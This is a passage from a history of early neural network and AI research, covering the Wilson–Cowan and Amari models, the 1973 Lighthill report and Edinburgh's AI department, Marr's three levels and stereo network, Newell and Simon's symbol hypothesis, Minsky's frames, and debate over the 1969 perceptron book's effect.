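Suppose each firing cell excites others within a distance of 1 with strength 2 and inhibits those between 1 and 4 with strength 1, and the constant input h is −1. W(a), the input that a firing stretch of length a gives the cells at its edges, rises to 2 at a length of 1 and then falls as 3 − a, so it equals 1 at two lengths, 0.5 and 2. At a length of 1, the edge cells get a total of 2 − 1 = 1, which is above the threshold of 0, so the stretch widens. At 2.5, they get 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the stretch shrinks. A stretch that starts longer than 0.5 therefore settles at 2, while a shorter one gets too little excitation and dies out.

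The bump can rest anywhere on the line, so its position can serve as a memory of where a stimulus was. A weak, uneven input moves the bump towards where the input is stronger, until both edges receive the same amount. Input peaks much narrower than the bump do not stop its movement. Two bumps close together merge, while bumps somewhat further apart repel each other.

### What the theorists could and could not test

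Wilson and Cowan compared their results with three kinds of measurement. The first came from an experiment on vision by Derek Fender and Bela Julesz, who showed a separate picture to each eye. Once people had fused the two pictures into one, the pictures could be moved further apart without breaking the fusion than the distance at which they had first fused. This is hysteresis, but the experiment did not show which cells cause it. The second came from the thalamus, the brain's main relay station for the senses. When an experimenter held a monkey's wrist at a constant angle, some cells there fired rhythmically, and both their average rate and the frequency of the rhythm rose with the angle, as in the model. The third, the fading oscillation of brain voltage after a brief stimulus, was weak evidence. Wilson and Cowan wrote that the match "should not be taken too seriously", because it is easy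 to design a system that produces such an oscillation.

Nobody could measure the strengths of connections between neurons in living tissue, so Wilson and Cowan chose values that produced the behaviour they wanted to study. They also knew of no one who had looked for a collective rhythm in a local group of cells under constant stimulation. Testing their theorem about oscillation would have required separate control of the inputs to excitatory and inhibitory cells. Experimenters gained much of that control only in the 2000s, when they learned to make chosen types of cell respond to light.

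Amari did not compare his field with data. Some of the best evidence for it came in 2015, when Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman filmed a bump of activity in a ring-shaped part of the fruit fly's brain. The bump moved around the ring as the fly turned, and persisted in the dark. Grossberg's equation for shares fitted Frank Werblin's 1971 finding that in the retina of the mudpuppy, a salamander, brighter surroundings shift a cell's response curve towards stronger light without flattening it.

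Bard Ermentrout and Cowan adapted the equations in 1979 to show that an overexcited sheet of cortex can develop stripes of activity. Because the retina's map on the cortex is distorted, stripes there correspond to circles, spokes or spirals in the visual field, which are common shapes in drug-induced hallucinations. Later versions of the equations model epileptic seizures. To model the slow alternation that people see when each eye views a different picture, Wilson had to add another equation for cells that tire over about a second.

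*Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a 2022 review, describes the Wilson–Cowan model as seemingly the most influential in computational neuroscience after the equations for the nerve impulse. Researchers now simulate whole brains by placing a pair of populations in each region and linking the regions with long-range connections. *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit*, published in December 2025, includes the model in software that estimates the parameters of such simulations from recordings. The original equations describe only average activity. In *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, Cowan, Neuman and van Drongelen (2016) used versions with random fluctuations to account for recordings of the resting cortex. Even those versions would not help explain timing differences far shorter than a nerve impulse, such as the 10-microsecond difference in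 a sound's arrival at the two ears that people use to locate it.

### Feedback and the perceptron theorems

Minsky and Papert's theorems concern a machine that classifies a picture in one pass, by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. In a network with feedback, each moment's output becomes part of the next moment's input. If the units have thresholds and update in steps, the theorems still limit what each unit can compute in a single step. But after a hundred steps, a unit connected only to its neighbours receives information from a hundred neighbourhoods away.

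A network can test whether a figure is connected by spreading a mark through it. A loop-free network can need thousands of layers to do this, but a single sheet of units with feedback can repeat the same step thousands of times.

Cowan, in *Neural networks*, points out that McCulloch and Pitts's networks of 1943 are equivalent to finite-state automata, which are idealised computers with a fixed amount of memory. Because the networks could contain loops, they can carry out any computation that such a machine can, including Minsky and Papert's serial program for connectedness.

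## The Lighthill report and brain modelling in Britain

Willshaw designed his Associative Net at Edinburgh University under Longuet-Higgins, in a department whose founder wanted to build intelligent robots. The department depended heavily on funding from the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public sponsor of science in British universities. In 1973 the SRC published a survey of artificial intelligence by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He attacked the work on robots and the hope of general-purpose intelligent programs, but approved of computer models of the brain as long as they stayed close to the biology.

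### Two aims in one department

Donald Michie worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, as Turing did, and came to believe that machines could think and learn. In 1963, while Reader in Surgical Science at Edinburgh, he started a small research group in a flat. It grew into the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966 (Howe, 2007, *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*). Michie persuaded Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory to join him from Cambridge.

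The founders disagreed about what the subject was for. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two hoped that computer models would explain how people perceive and think. By 1973 Michie's side had a robot, Freddy II, that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, adds that the founders also competed for computers and argued over who should do the administration. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970 with money from the Medical Research Council. The university then turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence, in which each research group was a small department.

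### Why the SRC wanted an outsider

Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, approached Lighthill in September 1971. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which contains Lighthill's survey and four replies, opens with his explanation. The SRC was receiving more and more applications for work in AI, from several disciplines, and Flowers wanted a general view from somebody outside the field. Edinburgh was also pressing for a PDP-10, the expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. Howe, who had taken over Gregory's group, says instead that the SRC had heard about the quarrels at Edinburgh. Both could be true, since a divided department's request for an expensive computer is a good reason to seek outside advice.

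Lighthill's advice was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that the SRC had given him a preliminary steer. Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics who had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, also believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Research on intelligence in general, with no particular use or brain in mind, was unlikely to appeal to him.

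Lighthill spent two months on the survey and later charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. He listed Marr, Willshaw and Hubel among his sources, as well as Minsky and Michie. He finished in July 1972. The version that the SRC published early in 1973 omitted his comments on particular British projects.

### Automation, robots and the nervous system

Lighthill sorted the field by the purpose of the work:

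| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | To replace people at particular tasks | Reading handwriting, assembling products, working out chemical structures | Some solid results, best pursued close to the people who will use them |
| B: building robots | To form a bridge between A and C | Hand-eye machines, chess programs, programs that stack imaginary blocks | Very discouraging, with no convincing reason for the work |
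| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | To explain how brains work | Models of the cerebellum, visual cortex, memory and language | Some solid results, best pursued close to psychology and neurobiology |

Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program counted as one. Agar points out that Lighthill's scheme was very similar to a map Michie had drawn for the SRC in the mid-1960s, which had automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

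Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program with ten choices at each step faces a million possible sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Programs coped only when their designers supplied a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Even then, the best chess programs played no better than a good club player. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose intelligent program was as remote as ever. He expected AI to split within 25 years, with A joining engineering and C joining biology and psychology.

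Lighthill did not object to symbolic programs in themselves. He praised DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments, and the programming languages that AI researchers had developed. He gave his warmest praise to Terry Winograd, whose program at MIT could hold a conversation about imaginary blocks on a table. But he thought Winograd's main contribution was to the psychology of language, which put it in category C, and he doubted that the methods would work for a much larger subject.

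### What he said about neural models

Lighthill's first example of category C was the use of neural nets to test a hypothesis about the cerebellar cortex. This description fits the theory Marr published in 1969. Lighthill also listed models of the visual cortex and of associative recall. He thought that people with mathematical training might do this work best, after long study of the anatomy and physiology of the nervous system.

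Lighthill reported mixed results. Most of those who had entered the field around 1960 admitted that their early optimism had been naive. Psychology had benefited most, because computer models can reveal that a theory does not work. Some researchers wanted experimental psychologists and physiologists to have all the computer time they needed before theorists got any. Others defended the theorists, and pointed to neural networks that might recall associated items, classify things by their attributes or generalise from examples.

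Lighthill accepted that speculative theorists have a role, as they do in physics, but observed that some of the most significant work on neural nets had stayed close to local biological data. Some of the most remarkable discoveries about the visual cortex had needed no computer model. He warned theorists against the "besetting applied-mathematics sin" of not bothering to master the experimental facts. He also suspected that no software could reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself, because the brain does much of its work with specialised hardware.

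Lighthill did not mention perceptrons or the 1969 book. His advice would have suited some networks of the period better than others. Marr and von der Malsburg had built their models around known wiring, while Rosenblatt's random connections represented a general idea about the cortex. A network offered as a practical reading machine would have belonged in category A, where Lighthill judged work on machine learning harshly. He thought that machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, and that machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

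### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, which would discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not any animal uses them and whether or not they are the cheapest way to do a job. He argued that most ideas had passed from B to A and C, and that researchers learned their trade in B, so the other two areas would suffer without it. He defended robots because they force researchers to deal with the real world. No one realised how messy pictures of solid objects are until machines had to interpret them. Lighthill had also suggested that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

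Sutherland defended AI as a subject, but he thought that Britain had little first-class basic work in it and that much British work lagged about seven years behind the American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum, such as a million pounds, at once, and proposed sending young researchers to America and giving generous support to the few people who deserved it.

Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, but disagreed about which part of category C mattered most. He wrote that models of the brain's circuits should respect the anatomy, but that circuits are only the hardware, and understanding a computer also requires understanding its programs. He predicted that for some time the most valuable work would express theories of language, vision and other abilities as computer programs rather than as mathematical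 models of the brain. He made this prediction three years after publishing such a model with Willshaw and Buneman, and despite calling recent work on the neocortex, probably Marr's, excellent.

He proposed the name "cognitive science" for the group of subjects concerned with thought and perception. Bushell describes him as firmly on Lighthill's side, which is slightly too strong, because he also sympathised with Sutherland's case for basic research.

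Michie attacked the survey's methods as well as its conclusions. He objected that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie also rejected Lighthill's view of robots as a bridge between automation and the study of the brain. He regarded a robot as test equipment, like a wind tunnel, and argued that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight. AI needed a comparable theory of intelligence, which he admitted was still primitive. Michie also repeated the request for a PDP-10, mainly so that British researchers could run American programs.

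The analogy with aerodynamics answers the charge that category B had no purpose. It is a weaker answer to the charge that B had made little progress, because engineers could already use aerodynamics to predict how a wing would behave.

McCarthy, at Stanford, made the same objection in more general terms in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main business, the study of information and problem solving independent of any application or any brain. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he also thought that too many AI papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked, and that progress had been only moderate.

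Lighthill's critics judged neural networks more harshly than he did. A perceptron recognises patterns by dividing up a space whose dimensions are features of the picture, and Sutherland counted this method among the very crude approaches of twenty years earlier. McCarthy thought it implausible that Hebb's cell assemblies could learn much without some additional organisation. He also cited Minsky's proof in his doctoral dissertation that networks of almost any model neuron can compute anything, and concluded that the structure of the neuron has no bearing on which higher mental processes are possible.

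The conclusion is too strong. Minsky's result is about what a network can represent, not how many neurons it needs or whether it could learn. McCarthy argued more convincingly that physiologists could not yet measure the higher functions that AI programs modelled, so the two fields had little to offer each other.

### Money and posts after 1973

In June 1973 the BBC filmed Michie, Gregory and McCarthy debating Lighthill at the Royal Institution. Nilsson and ten other American researchers had written to Flowers in May, and Rosen, whose group at SRI had built Minos, wrote to him in June.

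Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly". Howe, who lived through it, describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted a decade. At Edinburgh, however, support shrank and changed direction but did not end. In 1974 a university committee under the physicist Norman Feather recommended keeping AI but reorganising it. A single Department of Artificial Intelligence replaced the School, Michie got a separate research unit, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. The department gained posts at first. Alan Bundy, a research assistant who had expected to leave Edinburgh, told Archives of IT that he received its first lectureship.

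Williams (2024) calls the following years "a lean time". By 1979 the department had only four academic staff, partly because Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin had moved that year to the university's computer science department, where they continued working on the theory of computation.

The small department still did important work. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a logic programming language that strongly influenced Japan's large computing programme of the 1980s. His compiler ran on the PDP-10, the computer Michie had wanted, by then renamed the DEC System-10. Bundy studied how a program can reason about its own search for a proof, and Howe developed computer-based lessons for schoolchildren. The department taught its first undergraduate course in 1974–75 and launched a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. Nearly all of this work was symbolic AI, so Lighthill's criticism did not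 drive symbolic methods out of Edinburgh.

In October 1982 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, a mathematician, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. A month later Lighthill claimed in a letter that his survey had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by allowing the university to move Michie to the sidelines. This is hard to reconcile with the department having only four academic staff, though the reorganisation probably reduced the quarrelling. The larger change came in 1983 with the Alvey programme, through which the government paid companies and universities to work together on computing. Successful expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to practical problems, had made AI respectable again, and the department grew to fifteen academic staff.

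Staff numbers at one university are only a rough guide to the SRC's national spending, but they are enough to show that British AI did not stop and that Edinburgh suffered badly in the late 1970s.

Lighthill approved of brain modelling and spared it from his attack, but his approval did not create a programme for it. He deliberately made no costed recommendations. Longuet-Higgins held a Royal Society research professorship until he retired in 1988, so his post never depended on the SRC. At Sussex he worked on computer vision, among other things. At Edinburgh, the School of Epistemics, devoted to formal models of perception, thought and language, became the Centre for Cognitive Science in 1985. "Cognitive science", the name Longuet-Higgins had proposed in his reply to Lighthill, thus took hold, and so to a large extent did his preference for studying the programs of the mind before its circuits.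 In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie called the separation of cognitive science from practical AI a "shotgun divorce".

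## David Marr's change of method and the case for symbolic AI

Like Longuet-Higgins, David Marr turned from modelling brain circuits to working with programs in the early 1970s. He had explained the cerebellum cell by cell in 1969, and in 1973 he accepted an invitation from Minsky and Papert to the AI Laboratory at MIT. He worked there on vision and died in 1980 at the age of 35. His book on vision, published in 1982, explains why he changed his approach.

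### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Vision* (1982), Marr recalled that he had once believed truth to be "basically neural". Many physiologists thought the same. In 1953 Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fired most strongly when he moved a small dark disc in front of the eye. Frogs snap at such discs, so the cells looked like bug detectors. In 1972 Charles Gross and his colleagues reported cells in the monkey's cortex that responded to hands. Barlow proposed in the same year that describing what single cells do, and how they influence one another, is enough to understand the nervous system.

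Marr's theory of the cerebellum belonged to this programme, and it disappointed him even if it was right. An engineer building a versatile mechanical arm could learn from it that the arm would need a large, simple memory, but not what to put in the memory or why. Similarly, knowing that a monkey has hand cells does not help a programmer write a program that recognises hands. Physiologists described how cells behave and psychologists described how people behave, but Marr thought that neither group had explained what the visual cortex was doing.

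At MIT Marr learned how hard it is to find the edges of things, which Hubel and Wiesel's cells had made seem easy. The people writing vision programs knew that an important edge may cause no visible change in brightness, that texture produces many false edges, and that a real edge often fades out a little way along.

Marr did not adopt symbolic AI uncritically. He complained that AI researchers treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task, and that often the only way to tell whether a program could handle a new case was to run it. He was equally critical of mathematicians who modelled the brain. In a 1975 review, which his former student Shimon Ullman quotes in a foreword to *Vision*, Marr accused the contributors to one collection of seeking a general theory "instead of tackling any of the particular problems at hand".

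The complaint applies to some models of the decade more than others. Willshaw had designed his network for a definite task, recalling one pattern from another. Von der Malsburg showed how cells could come to prefer lines at particular angles, but did not explain what an animal gains from having them.

### Three levels

Marr's remedy was to ask three kinds of question about any system that processes information. His example was a cash register:

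| Level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | What does it work out, and why that? | The sum of the prices |
| Representation and algorithm | In what form does it hold the information, and what steps does it follow? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Gear wheels or transistors |

The "why" at the first level is easy to overlook. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying in two lots costs the same as paying in one, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr wrote that these four conditions define addition, which is slightly too strong. Taking the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices also satisfies them, and two £1 items would then cost £1.26. If prices are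 in whole pence, adding the condition that any number of penny items costs that number of pence is enough to define addition.

The second level allows more choice. To add 47 and 38 in decimal digits, the register adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, and reaches 85. In binary the same sum is 101111 + 100110 = 1010101, and the carries occur in different places. A child with a pencil may follow the same decimal steps as the register, using different hardware.

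Marr developed the scheme with Tomaso Poggio, a physicist then working in Tübingen. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels instead of the later three, separating the choice of mechanisms from the hardware that realises them. He regarded the first level as the most important. In *Vision* he compared anyone who hopes to explain perception from nerve cells alone to someone who examines feathers to find out how birds fly. Michie had made a similar comparison with aerodynamics in his reply to Lighthill.

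Marr described the levels as only loosely connected. He treated the difference between serial and parallel machines as a matter of algorithm, because a programmer can rewrite any parallel program to run one step at a time. But Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems show how much the hardware can matter. A serial program can decide whether a figure is connected using very little memory, while a perceptron needs units that cover more and more points as the picture grows. Explaining how an animal does this therefore requires knowing what its brain is made of. Marr partly accepted this point. He noted that a brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as cells, because nerve fibres are easy to grow, and that some algorithms suit such a machine better than others.

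### A network that sees depth

Marr's best-known example of the method was a network. Because our eyes are a few centimetres apart, the relative positions of a near object and a far one differ slightly between the two eyes' images. The brain can judge depth from this difference, called disparity, if it can match points in one image to the corresponding points in the other.

Bela Julesz had shown in 1960 that people can find the matching points in two images without first recognising anything in them. His computer filled a square with random dots, copied it, shifted a central region of the copy sideways and filled the gap with new dots. Each picture alone looks like noise. When a person views one picture with each eye, a square appears to float in front of the background.

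Stereo matching is difficult because most of the possible matches are wrong. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairs and only four are correct. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, used two facts about the world to find the correct ones. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have at most one match. Matter holds together in objects with fairly smooth surfaces, so disparity should change gradually almost everywhere.

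They built these rules into the connections of a network with one unit for every possible match. Matches that use the same dot inhibit each other, and neighbouring matches with the same disparity excite each other. At each step a unit is on if

E − εI + C > θ

where E is the number of active neighbours with the same disparity, I is the number of active rivals, and C is 1 if the match was possible at the start and 0 otherwise. The constants ε (epsilon) and θ set the strength of the inhibition and the threshold.

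Take four evenly spaced dots that appear in the same places in both eyes, and let all 16 units start on. Each match has six rivals, three for each of its two dots. Choose ε = 0.25 and θ = 2 for this small case, and let every match support all the others with the same disparity:

| Disparity | Matches | Support for each | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| one place, either way | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
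| two places | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| three places | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

Only the four correct matches exceed the threshold. At the next step, each of them has a total of 4 because the competing matches are off. Every wrong match has a total of 0.5, so the pattern no longer changes.

Marr and Poggio's simulation had seven layers of units, one for each disparity from −3 to 3. In one test, half of the squares in each picture were filled, and the network found the hidden shape, a stack of steps like a wedding cake, in 14 rounds. It also worked when only 5 per cent of the squares were filled, provided that the threshold varied with the amount of activity, and it filled in the blank areas between them. It failed on a disparity of 6, for which it had no units. Marr and Poggio later proved, with Günther Palm, that arrangements obeying both rules are stable and that the network settles under a wide range of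 parameter values.

So Marr had not given up networks. Like von der Malsburg's and Amari's networks, his and Poggio's uses threshold units, local excitation and inhibition between rivals. Marr and Poggio cited Marr's 1971 theory of the hippocampus for the idea of a threshold that follows activity. Their network does not learn, however, because they worked out its connections from the two rules. ARPA helped to pay for it through an ONR contract with the AI Laboratory, so the agency's money reached at least one such network in the 1970s, though as part of its general support for a centre of symbolic AI.

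Marr used rival stereo networks as evidence for his method. In a network that Parvati Dev published in 1975, matches inhibited each other if they lay in the same direction from the viewer. This implies that a person can see only one surface in any direction, but someone looking into a shallow lake can see both the water's surface and the bottom. Fukushima, working with Yuzo Hirai, got the rule about single matches right but left out the rule about smooth surfaces. Marr argued that these modellers had gone wrong because they had not first worked out what the network should compute.

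But Marr's analysis of the problem did not show him how the brain solves it. In 1976 Marr and Poggio left open whether the brain works like their network, and by 1979 they had decided that it does not. Unlike the network, people need eye movements to see much depth. People can also match two pictures when one is badly blurred or 15 per cent larger than the other. And cells in the visual cortex seemed to fall into about three groups, for near, far and roughly zero disparity, instead of the many layers the network required.

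Marr also changed his mind about the experiment by Fender and Julesz that Wilson and Cowan had compared with their own equations. People could keep two pictures fused while the experimenters pulled them apart by about two degrees, but matching worked only within about a third of a degree. Marr concluded that the effect probably came from a separate memory that holds the result of the matching.

Marr and Poggio replaced the network with a method that matches blurred versions of the pictures first. Blurred pictures have few features, so there are few wrong matches. The rough result then directs the eyes to a position where the fine details nearly coincide. Marr stressed that the theory of the computation stayed the same. That is a point in its favour, but it also shows that such a theory is compatible with many algorithms, and he and Poggio needed experiments on human vision to choose between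 them.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a broader case for symbols in October 1975, when they received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns called symbols, expressions built from them, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. A program about toy blocks might hold the expression ON A B, meaning that block A is on block B.

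An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes, and the system can carry these out, as a computer runs a stored program. Newell and Simon also required, among other things, that a symbol can stand for any expression and that the system can build and alter expressions without restriction. Every general-purpose computer comes close to meeting these conditions.

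Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to have the general intelligence of a person. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including the human brain, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They compared the hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, which guides researchers towards a certain sort of cause but has many exceptions.

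Newell and Simon called this an empirical claim and offered three kinds of evidence. The first was twenty years of programs. Chess programs at first played legal moves with some sign of purpose, then reached the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years were competing with serious amateurs. Other programs interpreted pictures, handled ordinary language or controlled a mechanical hand. The second was psychology. Newell and Simon had recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on problems, and used the records to design the General Problem Solver, a program meant to separate methods of problem solving from knowledge of any one subject. The third was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how a person or a machine could act intelligently.

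They considered only two possible rivals, both schools of psychology. Behaviourism explains behaviour by learned links between stimulus and response, and Gestalt theory explains perception by laws about how wholes form. They rejected both because neither had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and neither had stated its theory as precisely as a program.

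### Minsky's frames

Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, was less satisfied with the state of symbolic AI. He thought most theories in the field, and in psychology, had broken knowledge into pieces too small to explain common sense. He proposed a larger unit, the frame, a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. A frame has fixed parts, which are always true of the situation, and "slots" for particulars. A slot may require a certain kind of filler, and it normally has a typical default value that the program uses until it receives other information. A program told only that there was a party could assume that there were a cake and presents, then drop the cake if told there was none.

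Minsky used linked frames to explain why seeing feels instantaneous. Suppose a person sees two faces of a cube, A on the left and B on the right, and steps to the right. Face A disappears, B becomes the left face, and a new face C appears. A program that started afresh would have to analyse B again and would lose A. A program with a frame for each viewpoint, and slots that the frames share, keeps its descriptions of A and B and has to work out only C, and it has nothing new to work out if the person steps back.

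Minsky admitted, under the heading "Apology!", that he often described structures without the processes that would use them. He later recalled in *The Frame Idea*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, that the essay influenced the next decade of AI although most readers found it too vague. He thought a more detailed version might have done worse, because other scientists might have tested it and found it inadequate instead of adding their own ideas.

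### Was there no rival?

By October 1975 several network models were in print. Willshaw had calculated how many bits his net stored per switch, Kohonen and Anderson had given the equations for their memories, and von der Malsburg and Fukushima had published simulations with every constant listed. None of these models can be dismissed as too vague, and most were much more precise than frames.

Newell and Simon's other objection, that a rival had to show its mechanisms could handle complex tasks, would have been a strong one. The cognitron distinguished five digits, and von der Malsburg's sheet sorted nine bars of light. No network played chess or held a conversation, and none planned a sequence of actions as the programs of the SRI robot Shakey did. Networks met that standard only decades later, with far more units and computing power.

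Newell and Simon's appeal to the lack of rivals was fair for reasoning and problem solving, which need many steps, but wrong for memory and recognition. They listed long-term memory among the areas of psychology that symbolic models dominated, but those models had specific competitors there. An associative memory recalls a name from a face without any expression that designates the person, and it cannot build arbitrary new expressions, so it is not a symbol system by their definition. This does not refute their hypothesis, because a memory alone is not generally intelligent, but they should have listed it as a rival. The omission is odd because their lecture adapted the title of a well-known paper by McCulloch, who had helped to invent the model neuron.

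Minsky knew about the alternatives. He wrote in 1974 that people who disliked serial, symbolic theories of vision usually offered a "holism" that never became a technical proposal, and that attempts to use holograms had done no better than the Gestalt theorists. He accepted perceptrons as possible parts of a theory of perception, "But as ingredients only!", because they failed on complicated scenes with several objects. This was a good objection, and Rosenblatt had raised it against his own machine in 1962. Minsky also thought it obvious that parallel processing might help with simple features and with depth from two eyes. Marr and Poggio applied their network to depth from two eyes two years later.

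He missed a resemblance between the two approaches, though. An associative memory that restores a whole pattern from a fragment does roughly what a frame does with its defaults, without searching for the right frame. But a frame also keeps guesses separate from observations and records which child gave the present and which received it. No network of 1974 had a good way to do either.

Olazaran argues that once scientists regard a controversy as settled, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to make its views look plausible. This may help explain why Newell and Simon looked for rivals only in psychology. But they also had good evidence for symbolic programs, and that evidence did not depend on the failure of networks. A young researcher in 1975 who wanted to build a system that solved hard problems had sound reasons to choose the symbolic approach.

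### Too many constants and too few experiments

AI researchers could test a chess program by seeing whether it won, but a model of the cortex could behave exactly as its designer hoped and still be wrong about the cortex. A model with enough adjustable parameters can match many different results, and modellers such as Wilson and Cowan had to choose most of their parameter values without measurements.

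Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, took up brain research in the late 1970s. In *Thinking about the Brain* (1979), an essay in *Scientific American*, he warned against treating the brain as a black box and studying only what goes in and comes out. Unless the box is very simple, several theories soon explain the results equally well, and further experiments mostly reveal more complications. Crick wanted a way to stain all the neurons connected to a given one and a way to switch off all the neurons of a single type, but experimenters did not have both methods until the 2000s.

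Crick (1980) was blunter in a lecture at Stanford the following March. He said that nobody knew how we see anything, or which chemical carried the signal at most synapses. Molecular biologists had advanced by purifying one component at a time, but a neuron taken out of the visual cortex would not behave as it does among its neighbours. He compared the great questions about the brain to protein folding, which is hard because so many parts interact at once.

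Even a clear prediction took a long time to test. Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum depended on one, and Ito's group published the experiment that went against it in 1982. Marr and Poggio wrote that only physiologists could settle whether the brain has many disparity layers or three groups of cells, and that the available evidence was not decisive.

### Hinton, La Jolla and the 1981 book

Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 under Longuet-Higgins, who was then losing interest in neural models. Hinton has often recalled that Longuet-Higgins urged him to switch to symbolic AI. His thesis, *Relaxation and Its Role in Vision* (1977), fell between the two approaches.

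Hinton's program looked for a puppet among overlapping rectangles. Any rectangle might be a trunk, a thigh or an upper arm, so the program listed the possible interpretations and gave each a number between 0 and 1. It then repeatedly adjusted all the numbers together. The numbers of two contradictory interpretations could not add up to more than 1, so both could not stay high, while an interpretation that fitted plausibly with others could rise. By the end, the numbers for the best consistent set of interpretations were near 1 and the rest were near 0. The method resembled Marr and Poggio's network, except that Hinton's units stood for statements such as "this rectangle is the trunk", which he had written by hand and the program did not learn.

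Hinton then went to the University of California, San Diego, to work with David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, two psychologists interested in how memory is organised. In June 1979 he and James Anderson held a small meeting in La Jolla. Hinton and Anderson published the resulting book, *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, in 1981. It brought together people who had been working far apart, including Willshaw, Kohonen and Terrence Sejnowski, who later built NETtalk.

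The book did not reject symbols. Scott Fahlman, who had trained at MIT, described parallel hardware for searching a network of facts, a standard symbolic structure. Hinton's own chapter showed how a network could store three-part facts, such as a person, a relationship and another person, as patterns of activity, and supply one part when given the other two. This partially answered the question of who gave the present to whom, and it offered a specific alternative for a task that researchers in symbolic AI regarded as theirs.

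Rumelhart, Hinton and James McClelland, another psychologist at San Diego, started a research group on such models in January 1982. The group's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) contains the long account of back-propagation. Crick, who worked nearby at the Salk Institute, joined the discussions. He and Chiho Asanuma wrote a chapter on the anatomy of the cortex, in which they objected that the modellers used units that excite some cells and inhibit others. Physiologists had not found cortical neurons that do both.

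## How much the 1969 book changed

When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, their supporters usually explained the earlier decline by saying that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book had killed the field. *Reflections on connectionist modeling* (2023) still describes the revival as the end of "a decade and a half in the wilderness". The evidence that the book killed the field is mixed, and Minsky, one of the main sources, changed his account of what happened.

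### What Minsky claimed in 1981 and 1988

Olazaran quotes a 1981 *New Yorker* profile in which Minsky said that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He thought the trouble was that the book was "too good". He said that he and Papert had spent a year too long on it and finished all the easy conjectures, which left nothing for a beginner to do, so ten years passed without another significant paper on the subject.

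A book could plausibly end a line of research this way, since students avoid a subject that offers them no thesis. The claims around this explanation are more doubtful. In 1969 Minsky and Papert guessed that perhaps a hundred groups were working on such machines, so several thousand papers would mean thirty or more from each. Albus published a theory of the cerebellum based on the perceptron in 1971, and Fukushima's cognitron followed in 1975. Minsky was closer to the truth if he meant only the mathematical theory of perceptrons, which is a much smaller subject than neural network research.

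In the prologue to their expanded edition of 1988, Minsky and Papert rejected the story that they had interrupted a promising line of work. They wrote that progress had already virtually halted because the field lacked adequate basic theories. Minsky told Olazaran much the same in 1989, and pointed out that SRI had given up perceptrons by the mid-1960s. But at a neural network conference in 1988, he had reportedly expressed regret about the book's "chilling effect".

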